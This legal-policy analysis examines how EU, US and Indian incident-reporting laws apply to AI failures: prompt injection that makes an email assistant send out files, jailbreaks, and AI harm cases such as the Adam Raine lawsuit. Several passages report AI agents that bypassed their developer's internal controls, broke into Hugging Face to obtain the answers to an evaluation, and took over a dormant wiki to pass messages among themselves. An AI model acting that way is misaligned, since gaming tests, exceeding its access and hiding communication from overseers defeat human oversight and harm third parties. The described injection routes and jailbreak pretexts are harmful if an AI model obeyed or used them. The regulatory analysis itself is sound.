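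The United States has a comparable law for critical infrastructure, but companies don't have to follow it yet. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which missed an October 2025 deadline for its final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. According to the law firm note *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the text of the final rule is not public, so the best guide to what it will cover is CISA's 2024 proposal. The proposal would require companies to report "substantial" incidents, such as a substantial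 loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a disruption of the company's business.

Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, also point out that all 50 states have breach-notification laws. Those laws cover certain kinds of personal information, so they don't apply to an incident that involves none.

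India has the shortest fixed deadline and the only list of reportable incidents here that mentions AI. CERT-In, its national cyber-response agency, issued directions in April 2022 that give companies and government bodies six hours to report any of 20 kinds of incident. The list includes attacks and malicious or suspicious activity affecting systems and software related to artificial intelligence and machine learning.

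| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline | Later deadlines | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Essential and important entities | Significant incident | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours; final report one month later | National response team or authority |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Major ICT-related incident | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness | 72 hours; final report within one month | Financial regulator |
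| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix (vulnerability) or one month after the 72-hour notice (incident) | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | Updates as facts emerge | CISA |
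| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Companies with traded shares | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from finding it material | Amendment if facts were missing | Public filing with the SEC |
| State breach laws (US) | Holders of certain personal information | Breach exposing that information | Varies by state | Varies by state | People affected, sometimes a state regulator |
| CERT-In directions (India) | Companies, service providers, government bodies | Any of 20 listed incidents | 6 hours from noticing | Further information on request | CERT-In |

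Addleshaw Goddard warns that the European reporting deadlines are only superficially similar, because they start at different times and the reports go to different authorities. A bank that sells its own mobile app might have to report the same incident under DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most of these laws count an event as a cyber incident if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. This means that someone sees something they shouldn't, something changes that shouldn't, or people can't use a service they need. The EU laws add authenticity, which concerns whether data come from their stated source.

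An injected instruction often causes an incident under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. If hidden text makes an assistant send a file to a stranger, the file is no longer confidential, whether it holds customers' names or the plans of a pumping station. Unlike the GDPR, NIS2 does not require a "breach of security". DORA is somewhat narrower than NIS2 because the event must also compromise the security of the firm's systems. But DORA uses NIS2's definition of security, the ability of systems to resist events that could compromise data, and an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email has failed to resist such an event.

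The American wording leads to much the same result. The SEC's definition requires an "unauthorized occurrence", and when the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it said that this includes accidental occurrences, even if nobody acted maliciously. A deliberate attack through an assistant fits the definition more easily, though a company might object that it had authorised the assistant to send email.

A jailbreak is harder to fit under cyber-incident rules. A user who gets weapon-building instructions from a public chatbot has changed no files and taken nobody's data, and the chatbot still works for everyone else. The best argument for calling this an incident is that the user has compromised the integrity of the service by making it give answers its developer did not intend.

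EU law partly supports that argument. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have defences against cyberattacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that act's security requirements generally satisfies Article 15. This would make little sense if manipulated inputs had nothing to do with product security. But both articles concern how companies build products, and a law can require defences against an attack without requiring a report each time one succeeds.

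The broad US federal definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, so it would cover a jailbreak more easily than CIRCIA's definition, which is limited to events that actually jeopardise information or systems.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and usually hides from users. If a user gets the chatbot to reveal it, the company has lost control of confidential information, so the leak meets the basic test. It will rarely meet a reporting threshold, because most system prompts contain little more than rules about tone and forbidden topics. The leak would be much more serious if the prompt contained a database password. A cloud provider might also have to report the leak under NIS2 if the prompt was valuable enough to be a trade secret.

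### When a prompt-injection weakness is "actively exploited"

Most companies that sell AI assistants know that their products can be vulnerable to prompt injection. The Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report this only if several conditions are met.

The weakness must be in a product the act covers. The act usually doesn't cover software that users only access remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the guidance the European Commission adopted in July. That excludes many chatbots used in a browser, but not an email program installed on a laptop, even if its assistant runs on the manufacturer's servers. The email program's assistant is included because the act covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

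The company selling the email program may have licensed the underlying model from an AI company. The law firm CMS argues that any business that builds a model into a product and sells that product under its own name is a manufacturer under the act. It adds that weaknesses involving commercial models typically arise in the integration, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. On this view, the company selling the email program can't leave the report to its model supplier.

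The weakness must also be a "vulnerability", which the European Union (2024) defines as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An assistant's tendency to follow hidden instructions fits the word "susceptibility" rather well.

Finally, there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a flaw found by ethical hackers, or by a laboratory testing for the manufacturer, is not reportable without evidence of earlier malicious use. EchoLeak, the weakness researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot, would therefore not have been reportable even if the duty had applied in 2025. It would have been reportable if there had been reliable evidence of even one theft, assuming the affected part of Copilot was a product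 under the act.

The manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, much as under the GDPR. According to the Commission's FAQs, it may learn of an exploit through customer complaints, threat reports or its own monitoring, but the reporting duty doesn't require it to monitor. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that the reporting platform doesn't yet record when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. A manufacturer that wants to prove it reported on time therefore has to keep its own records.

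A harder problem is how to count prompt injections. If every new wording that fools an assistant is a separate vulnerability, the manufacturer of a popular product could have to file reports every day. But if prompt injection as a whole is one vulnerability, the manufacturer could report it once and argue that it had nothing new to report about later attacks.

Defining the vulnerability by the route an attack takes through the product would be more workable. Suppose an assistant reads email from strangers and can send attachments without asking the user. That combination is a specific flaw that the manufacturer can fix by adding a confirmation step. A second attack that used different words but the same route would exploit the same vulnerability, while one that made the assistant leak data through a calendar invitation would exploit a different one. This definition also fits the act's deadline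 for the final report, which runs from the day a corrective or mitigating measure is available. Nobody has a complete cure for prompt injection, but a confirmation step is a mitigating measure.

The same reading would help with products that share a model. When attackers exploit a component in one product, the manufacturer of another product that contains it need not report if nobody can exploit the weakness there. For example, the manufacturer of an assistant that can't send anything out would have nothing to report, even though the assistant may be just as easy to fool.

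From 11 December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a vulnerability as known if, for example, it appears in a public database or the manufacturer's own tests have found it. Under the draft, manufacturers should weigh severity, exploitability and likely impact, which leaves room to sell an email assistant whose powers are narrow enough. Without that assessment, the rule could keep almost any email assistant off the market, since its manufacturer will know that some injection can probably fool it. Having to weigh these factors also gives manufacturers a reason to document the specific attack route as well as the general weakness.

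### The jailbreak and the email

A harmless jailbreak is almost certainly not reportable under the EU and US cyber rules. Even if a regulator accepted that the user had compromised the chatbot's integrity, the incident would not be severe, major, substantial or material. The Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't apply because the chatbot runs remotely. If the model runs on the user's own phone, the user normally owns the system, so nobody has exploited it without the owner's permission.

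Read literally, India's list could cover the jailbreak, because trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards is suspicious activity affecting AI software. CERT-In later explained in its FAQs that the six-hour deadline is for more serious events, such as severe intrusions, data leaks and incidents that threaten people's safety. A company would probably be safe not reporting a single jailbreak with no consequences, but it would have a weaker case for not reporting a method that unlocked instructions for a nerve agent.

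A company attacked with the help of a jailbreak may have to report the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a jailbroken AI agent had run a two-week attack on a European telecom company. The NIS2 directive would normally require a telecom company to report a significant attack of that kind. It doesn't require the developer of the jailbroken model to report that someone defeated the model's safeguards, even though only the developer can repair them.

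In the email case, whether the leak must be reported depends on what the file contains and who lost it. The heating company's list of 1,900 customers was reportable under the GDPR. It is doubtful that NIS2 would also require a report, even if the company is large enough and in a covered sector, because its services continued and the damage to customers might not be considerable. If a water utility's assistant sent out network diagrams and remote-access passwords for its pumping stations, the GDPR might not apply. But an attacker could use the file to cut off the water, so the leak is capable of causing severe disruption, and the utility would have 24 hours to give an early warning under NIS2. CIRCIA would probably require a report too if CISA keeps its 2024 wording, since losing those passwords is a substantial loss of confidentiality.

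For a bank, DORA's detailed rules give special weight to successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems. It is debatable whether an attacker who only sent an email has "accessed" anything, but they probably have, because they used the assistant to reach the file. A bank that disagreed could still have to report on other grounds, such as the number of clients affected and the cost. A listed company would need to ask whether the loss mattered to investors. Losing the unpublished terms of a merger might matter to them, but losing the heating company's customer list would not.

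The assistant's vendor may have a separate duty under the Cyber Resilience Act. In the heating company's case, the vendor found the hidden instructions in its logs on the Wednesday of the following week. If the assistant is part of an installed product, the vendor would have had to send an early warning by Thursday, or sooner if an earlier assessment had made it reasonably certain of the attack. Unlike the GDPR notice, which informs a data protection authority about the customers at risk, the vendor's report describes the weakness and goes to the national response team and ENISA. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the reporting platform is designed to reach the response teams in every EU country where the product is available. The vendor must also inform affected users. If the act covers the product, this is the European duty most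 likely to warn the next victim of prompt injection.

### The agent on another organisation's server

When an agent under test enters someone else's server, the owner sees an intrusion. This is true even if the agent read no personal data, because unauthorised entry can compromise the server's other data and its software. Whether the owner has to report the intrusion depends on how serious it was. Under NIS2, a hospital would probably have to report an agent that gained control of the server that schedules operations, even if the agent changed nothing, because the intrusion could have caused severe disruption. It probably would not have to report an agent that only looked around a server that stores canteen menus.

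For cloud providers and similar businesses, the 2024 implementing regulation treats successful access as a significant incident if it is unauthorised, "suspectedly malicious" and capable of causing severe disruption. A provider that discovers unauthorised access to its server has good reason to suspect malice. It may learn weeks later, after the deadline for its first report, that the access came from an AI agent whose testers meant no harm.

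CIRCIA would be less likely to cover the intrusion. CISA's 2024 proposal counts unauthorised access by itself only if it came through a compromised cloud or other outside provider, or through a supply-chain attack. Otherwise, the owner must have suffered a substantial loss or disruption. The law's exclusion for good-faith tests done at the owner's specific request would not apply, because the owner never asked for a test. A publicly listed owner would also have to disclose the intrusion to investors if it was material, but an intrusion that lasts an afternoon and affects one server usually isn't.

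The developer of the agent knows far more about what happened but is required to report much less. NIS2 concerns incidents with a significant impact on an organisation's own services, and the developer's services are running normally. CIRCIA applies to incidents that the reporting company itself experiences. The SEC's definition covers an event conducted "through" a company's systems, but the event must jeopardise that company's own systems or information. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to an internal test model that the developer has not put on the market. Australia's law on critical infrastructure has the same limitation, as the Medicare incident showed.

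The developer may still be a victim of its own agent. OpenAI said that the agents that reached Hugging Face had first bypassed its internal controls. If an agent takes over internal accounts or copies secret files on its way out of the developer's network, it has compromised the developer's systems, and the developer would have to assess that part of the event like any other intrusion. That part would also count as a control incident under voluntary US federal guidance. The developer could therefore report what the agent did to the developer's network and have no obligation to mention the other company.

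If the agent got in through a flaw in commercial server software, the software's manufacturer could be a third organisation with a duty to report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited. That phrase is an awkward fit for an agent whose testers wanted it to attack only a practice target. The exemption for good-faith research doesn't fit either, because it covers work meant to improve the security of the system's owner and users. The act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents, and this trigger may fit better. The early warning for a severe incident must say whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that an incident can be severe without them. A manufacturer with a day to decide should probably report and let the authorities determine how to classify the agent.

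Merken and Scarcella, like Fischer and Presta, see no clear duty under US law to disclose alarming AI behaviour found in testing unless it causes a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule.

### Filings that name an AI failure

No Item 1.05 filing from 2025 or 2026 is well known for naming a jailbreak, a prompt injection or an uninstructed agent as the cause of a material incident. Listed companies may still have had such incidents. The form requires the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of an incident, and a company could truthfully describe one of these as "unauthorised access", as it could in a GDPR notification. Reports under NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act go to authorities rather than the public, so outsiders can't check them for AI failures.

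CISA's forms may not provide much more information. On 9 November 2026, CISA published a more detailed incident reporting form, with options for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. One company could tick social engineering for a prompt injection while another ticked hacking for the same kind of incident, so the answers would be no easier to count than those on the EDPB's draft form.

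### What regulators could clarify

The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act and DORA. That guidance could usefully include a worked example in which hidden text makes an installed assistant send out a confidential file. The example should make clear whether the vulnerability is the wording, the general weakness or the route through the product, because manufacturers need to know that to decide what to report. It should also make clear whether an AI agent can be a malicious actor when nobody intended the attack. The guidance would not bind the EU's Court of Justice, but manufacturers and national authorities would probably follow it.

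CISA has an even better opportunity, because its final rule will be binding. It could state that deceiving an AI system into disclosing information counts as jeopardising that information "without lawful authority", the phrase in CIRCIA's definition. That would settle the email case for American utilities before any of them has to argue it. The SEC's staff could do the same for listed companies in a published answer.

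None of this would require the developer in the agent case to report what its agent did to someone else. That gap exists because of whom the laws cover, which only a legislature can change.

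## Harmful answers and the EU duty to report serious incidents

None of the data-protection or cyber laws described so far would require a report when a user follows a chatbot's advice and suffers a serious injury. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to tell a public authority when the system has caused a death or serious injury, even if nobody attacked it and no data leaked. But most public chatbots are not high-risk in the legal sense.

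An AI system can be high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The category depends on what the system is for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk while a far more capable general assistant is not.

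### What Article 73 requires

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

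The harm has to have happened, so nobody has to report a near miss under Article 73.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, a provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first.

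The report goes to the market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as a recall. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

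Article 73 doesn't require the company to tell the injured person, whereas the GDPR requires notice to the people affected by a high-risk breach. People who know they have been hurt may still not know that an AI system contributed. For example, a patient whose doctor missed a tumour may have no idea that software had marked the scan as clear.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This matters because a deployer, such as a hospital or employer, will often learn of the harm before the provider does.

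The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European law is stronger on this point than the US state laws, which LaRoche criticised for lacking rules on evidence. This requirement can be awkward for a provider that wants to repair a dangerous chatbot immediately, but a short message to the authority before the update would probably satisfy it.

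### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the words "directly or indirectly". Under the draft, an AI system counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if a human made a decision in between. In one example, a physician relies on a system's wrong analysis of a medical image and chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. In another, a lender refuses someone a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. The draft also describes a recruitment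 system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so the employer never sees them.

The draft sets a fairly low bar for harm to health. A condition that puts someone in hospital can be enough, as can a temporary impairment of a body function or a psychological illness that keeps a person from significant daily activities. If a user's delusions worsen in conversation with a chatbot, that harm could therefore qualify without any physical injury.

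The threshold is higher for infringements of fundamental rights. Article 3(49) doesn't say that an infringement must be serious or affect many people, but the Commission would count only those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The wrongly refused loan satisfies the causation test, but one refusal would probably not be reportable unless the system was turning away a whole group, such as people from certain neighbourhoods.

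For critical infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible, and the draft's examples include the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably restore. The hospital in the EDPB's example could restore its data from a backup, so its incident would not meet this test, even though the hospital should notify under the GDPR.

### When another law takes over

Article 73 narrows the duty for companies that already report under other EU laws. If a provider of an Annex III system is subject to an equivalent reporting duty, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of medical devices.

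The Commission's draft applies this to the NIS2 directive, to DORA's rules for financial firms and to the EU directive on critical entities. One of its examples is an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage. If the system fails and causes a blackout, the report goes to the authorities under the energy sector's rules. If it works as designed but systematically cuts off low-income areas, the discrimination is reportable under the AI Act.

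This reading may go further than the Act does. The Act narrows the duty when the provider itself is subject to an equivalent duty, but NIS2 usually puts the duty on the electricity company, and a small software firm that sold it the system may have no duty under NIS2. The draft is also inconsistent. In one passage, a provider that learns of an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act. In another, only violations of fundamental rights remain reportable for the same kinds of system. The final version would need to resolve this conflict, because on the second reading the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would rarely apply.

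Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships, which have their own safety laws. It stopped covering industrial machinery in July 2026. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### From what date?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026, delayed much of the AI Act. (The Digital Omnibus on data law is separate and still under negotiation.) It is hard to tell whether the AI omnibus also delayed Article 73.

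The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in another chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. On a literal reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date that remains in the amended *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists Article 73 as applicable from that day to providers of high-risk products.

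The difficulty with this reading is that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, arguably no system has the legal status that triggers the duty. Obligations for Annex I products were originally due to start in August 2027. The literal reading would also bring the reporting duty for these products forward by a year, which would be odd for a law meant to give companies more time.

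The better reading is therefore that the later dates apply. This matches the common summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which dates the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. No court appears to have ruled on this. A provider that learns of a death before those dates would be wise to report it anyway, since an unnecessary report has few drawbacks. The deployer's duty is clearer because Article 26 is in Section 3, so a hospital doesn't yet have to inform the provider under the AI Act on either reading.

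Many older systems will remain exempt even after 2027. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years if its provider did not change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. AI providers often update their products, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one would always count as a significant change.

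### The injury case as a medical system

Suppose the chatbot is a symptom checker that its maker sells as a medical device. A man describes chest pain, and the checker tells him to take an antacid and go to bed. He has a heart attack overnight and survives with permanent damage. The rules for products apply from August 2028. From then on, the checker is a high-risk system if device law requires an outside assessment, as it usually does for software meant to guide diagnosis or treatment.

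The injury easily meets the definition of a serious incident. The checker's answer probably kept the man from seeking treatment, and the draft guidance covers indirect causes. But the checker is a medical device, so its manufacturer reports the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead of Article 73. The regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health. If the hospital tells the manufacturer about the heart attack on 1 September, the report is probably due by 11 September. Article 73 would have allowed until 16 September, because its 10-day limit applies only to deaths.

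The AI Act could still require a second report. Suppose the manufacturer investigates and finds that the checker misses heart attacks in women far more often than in men. If that amounts to large-scale discrimination in breach of EU law, the manufacturer would have to report the pattern under the Act. The draft guidance was meant to show what device makers would still report under Article 73, but the Commission left the example blank.

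The medical examples in the draft can therefore mislead. Software that analyses scans is normally a medical device, so the misread image illustrates causation well but would rarely lead to an Article 73 report. Article 73 would cover a medical injury in full if the high-risk system were not a medical device. The high-risk systems in Annex III include those that rank emergency calls, for example. If an ambulance service used one that was not legally a medical device, and it put a caller with a heart attack at the back of the queue, the service would have to alert the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The provider would then have up to 15 days to report, or 10 if the caller died. If the provider did not answer the ambulance service within 24 hours, the service would have to make the report itself.

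### The same advice from a general chatbot

If the man instead types the same question into a general-purpose chatbot, gets the same answer and suffers the same injury, Article 73 almost certainly doesn't require the provider to report it to a market surveillance authority. The provider offers the chatbot for writing, coding, homework and conversation, and neither annex covers a general assistant simply because some people ask it about their health.

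The Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by how the provider describes it in instructions and advertising. A company that promoted its chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain is dangerous would struggle to argue that it had not offered a medical product. A disclaimer on a general assistant makes high-risk status less likely. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims, though users may ask medical questions anyway.

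Two other EU duties might apply. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face intrusion. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products without special safety rules, requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a product kills someone or seriously harms their health. The AI Act's preamble describes that regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", and it is unsettled whether a chatbot on a website is one. If it is, the second version of the injury case would be reportable without any change to the AI Act.

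The injured man has no duty to report, because a person using AI privately is not a deployer. He can complain to a market surveillance authority if he thinks someone has broken the AI Act. But he would have to know the Act exists and point to an infringement, which is difficult when the chatbot falls outside the Act's high-risk rules.

The Omnibus will also change which authority some companies report to. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system that runs on it, such as an exam-scoring system, will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure and for products such as medical devices.

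### If the injured user jailbroke the chatbot

A jailbreak could determine whether the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident under Article 73. It makes no difference for the general chatbot, because its provider has no duty to report under that article.

The draft guidance covers an incident only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a "reasonably foreseeable" way, which excludes "wrong, unexpected use". If the ambulance service's provider had trained its system not to recommend doses of prescription drugs, and a caller got a recommendation by claiming to be a nurse, the provider could argue that the caller deliberately defeated the safeguard, so the system did not fail.

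That would be a weak argument for such a simple trick. People have been telling chatbots for years that they are doctors or need something for a novel, and developers test for these claims. The Omnibus offers some support for treating such tricks as foreseeable. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and requires providers to maintain safeguards that take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures". The passage doesn't govern Article 73, but it shows that EU lawmakers regard at least some jailbreaks as ordinary misuse that a provider should plan for. They limited this to circumvention "without significant technical modification", which would probably exclude someone who downloaded a model, retrained it to remove its refusals and then followed its advice.

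If foreseeability depended only on whether the provider had expected the trick, a company that tested less would report less. The word "reasonably" helps avoid this, because an authority can ask what a competent provider would have foreseen.

Medical device law reaches a similar result through its definition of an incident, which includes malfunctions and user mistakes that result from how the device is designed to be operated. A deliberate jailbreak is hardly such a mistake, but a safeguard that a single sentence can bypass may well be a malfunction. If a patient is injured after jailbreaking a symptom checker, its maker would do better to report the injury and describe the jailbreak than to decide alone that the patient was to blame.

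### Reporting duties for devices, cars and companion chatbots

Some injuries caused by AI have been reportable for years under laws about particular products. The trigger is what most separates these duties.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Listed harm that has occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office |
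| EU medical device law | Manufacturer | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration in health | 15 days; 10 for death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| US medical device law | Manufacturer; hospitals have a separate duty | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
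| US crash-reporting order (June 2025 version) | Companies the regulator names | Crash with automated driving in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for grave crashes; monthly for some lesser ones | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |
| California companion-chatbot law | Operator of the chatbot | None; the operator reports yearly totals | Annually from 1 July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention |

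Medical device laws in the US and the EU require manufacturers to report some events in which nobody was harmed. If a nurse notices that an AI-controlled pump is about to deliver a fatal dose and switches it off, the manufacturer may have to report the malfunction, because the next nurse might not notice. The AI Act has no such rule, so Article 73 would require less reporting for a high-risk system outside medicine than device law has long required for an infusion pump. These device laws generally don't apply to a general chatbot whose developer hasn't offered it for diagnosis or treatment.

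The US crash rule applies regardless of what caused the crash. A company must report a sufficiently severe crash if its system was driving shortly beforehand, even if another driver ran a red light. Severe crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA publishes data from the reports. A company can't spend weeks deciding whether its software was at fault before reporting, and the regulator can look for patterns that one company would miss. However, many of the reports concern crashes the software did not cause.

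That trigger would be hard to copy for chatbots. A car's sensors usually record the crash, so the company has data on both the crash and what the software was doing. A chatbot's developer has the conversation but normally doesn't learn what the user did next, and the hospital or family that sees the injury may not know about the conversation. A chatbot rule could start the reporting period when the developer receives a credible complaint, a lawsuit or a request from a coroner. The developer would then have to report the injury without first accepting that the chatbot's answer caused it.

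California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made and describe their protocols, without including personal information about users. The state will publish the data. The law doesn't require operators to report individual deaths or injuries, even when their chatbot clearly played a part.

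### The death of Adam Raine

The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, illustrates the gap. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. According to their complaint, the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, and OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

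OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family says he did so by presenting his questions as research for a story, after the chatbot mentioned that it could help with fiction. This bears on whether the misuse was foreseeable under the draft guidance, because a pretext is hard to call unexpected if the product suggested it.

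OpenAI is not publicly known to have reported the death to any authority before the lawsuit, and no law clearly required it to. ChatGPT was not an approved medical device, so the FDA's reporting rules didn't apply. There was no data breach, and California's companion-chatbot law did not yet exist. The public learned of the case because two parents looked through a phone and were able to find a lawyer. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about how it handles users in distress.

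Regulators then had to ask for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. An agency can obtain far more information through such an order than through a reporting form, but it has to know enough to send one. In October OpenAI voluntarily published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is more than a million people a week.

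Article 73 would probably not have required a report of the same death in Europe, even if the article had fully applied, because ChatGPT is a general chatbot. California's annual reports will show how often operators referred users to a crisis service, but not how many of those users later died or how many users they never referred.

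## Frontier-model laws tested on the incidents of 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report only after a high-risk system has hurt someone. Lawmakers wrote the frontier-model rules for rarer events, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. California's law mostly requires reports after people have died or been injured, rather than early warnings, and New York and Illinois have adopted its definition. The EU's rule for the same developers also depends on harm, but its threshold is much lower.

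In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal evaluation they were taking. That spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone.

### What counts as an incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that a developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, but every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents.

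The threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, so a developer that trained a very capable model more efficiently might have no duty to report what that model does. The law only encourages reports about models below the threshold. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

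1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

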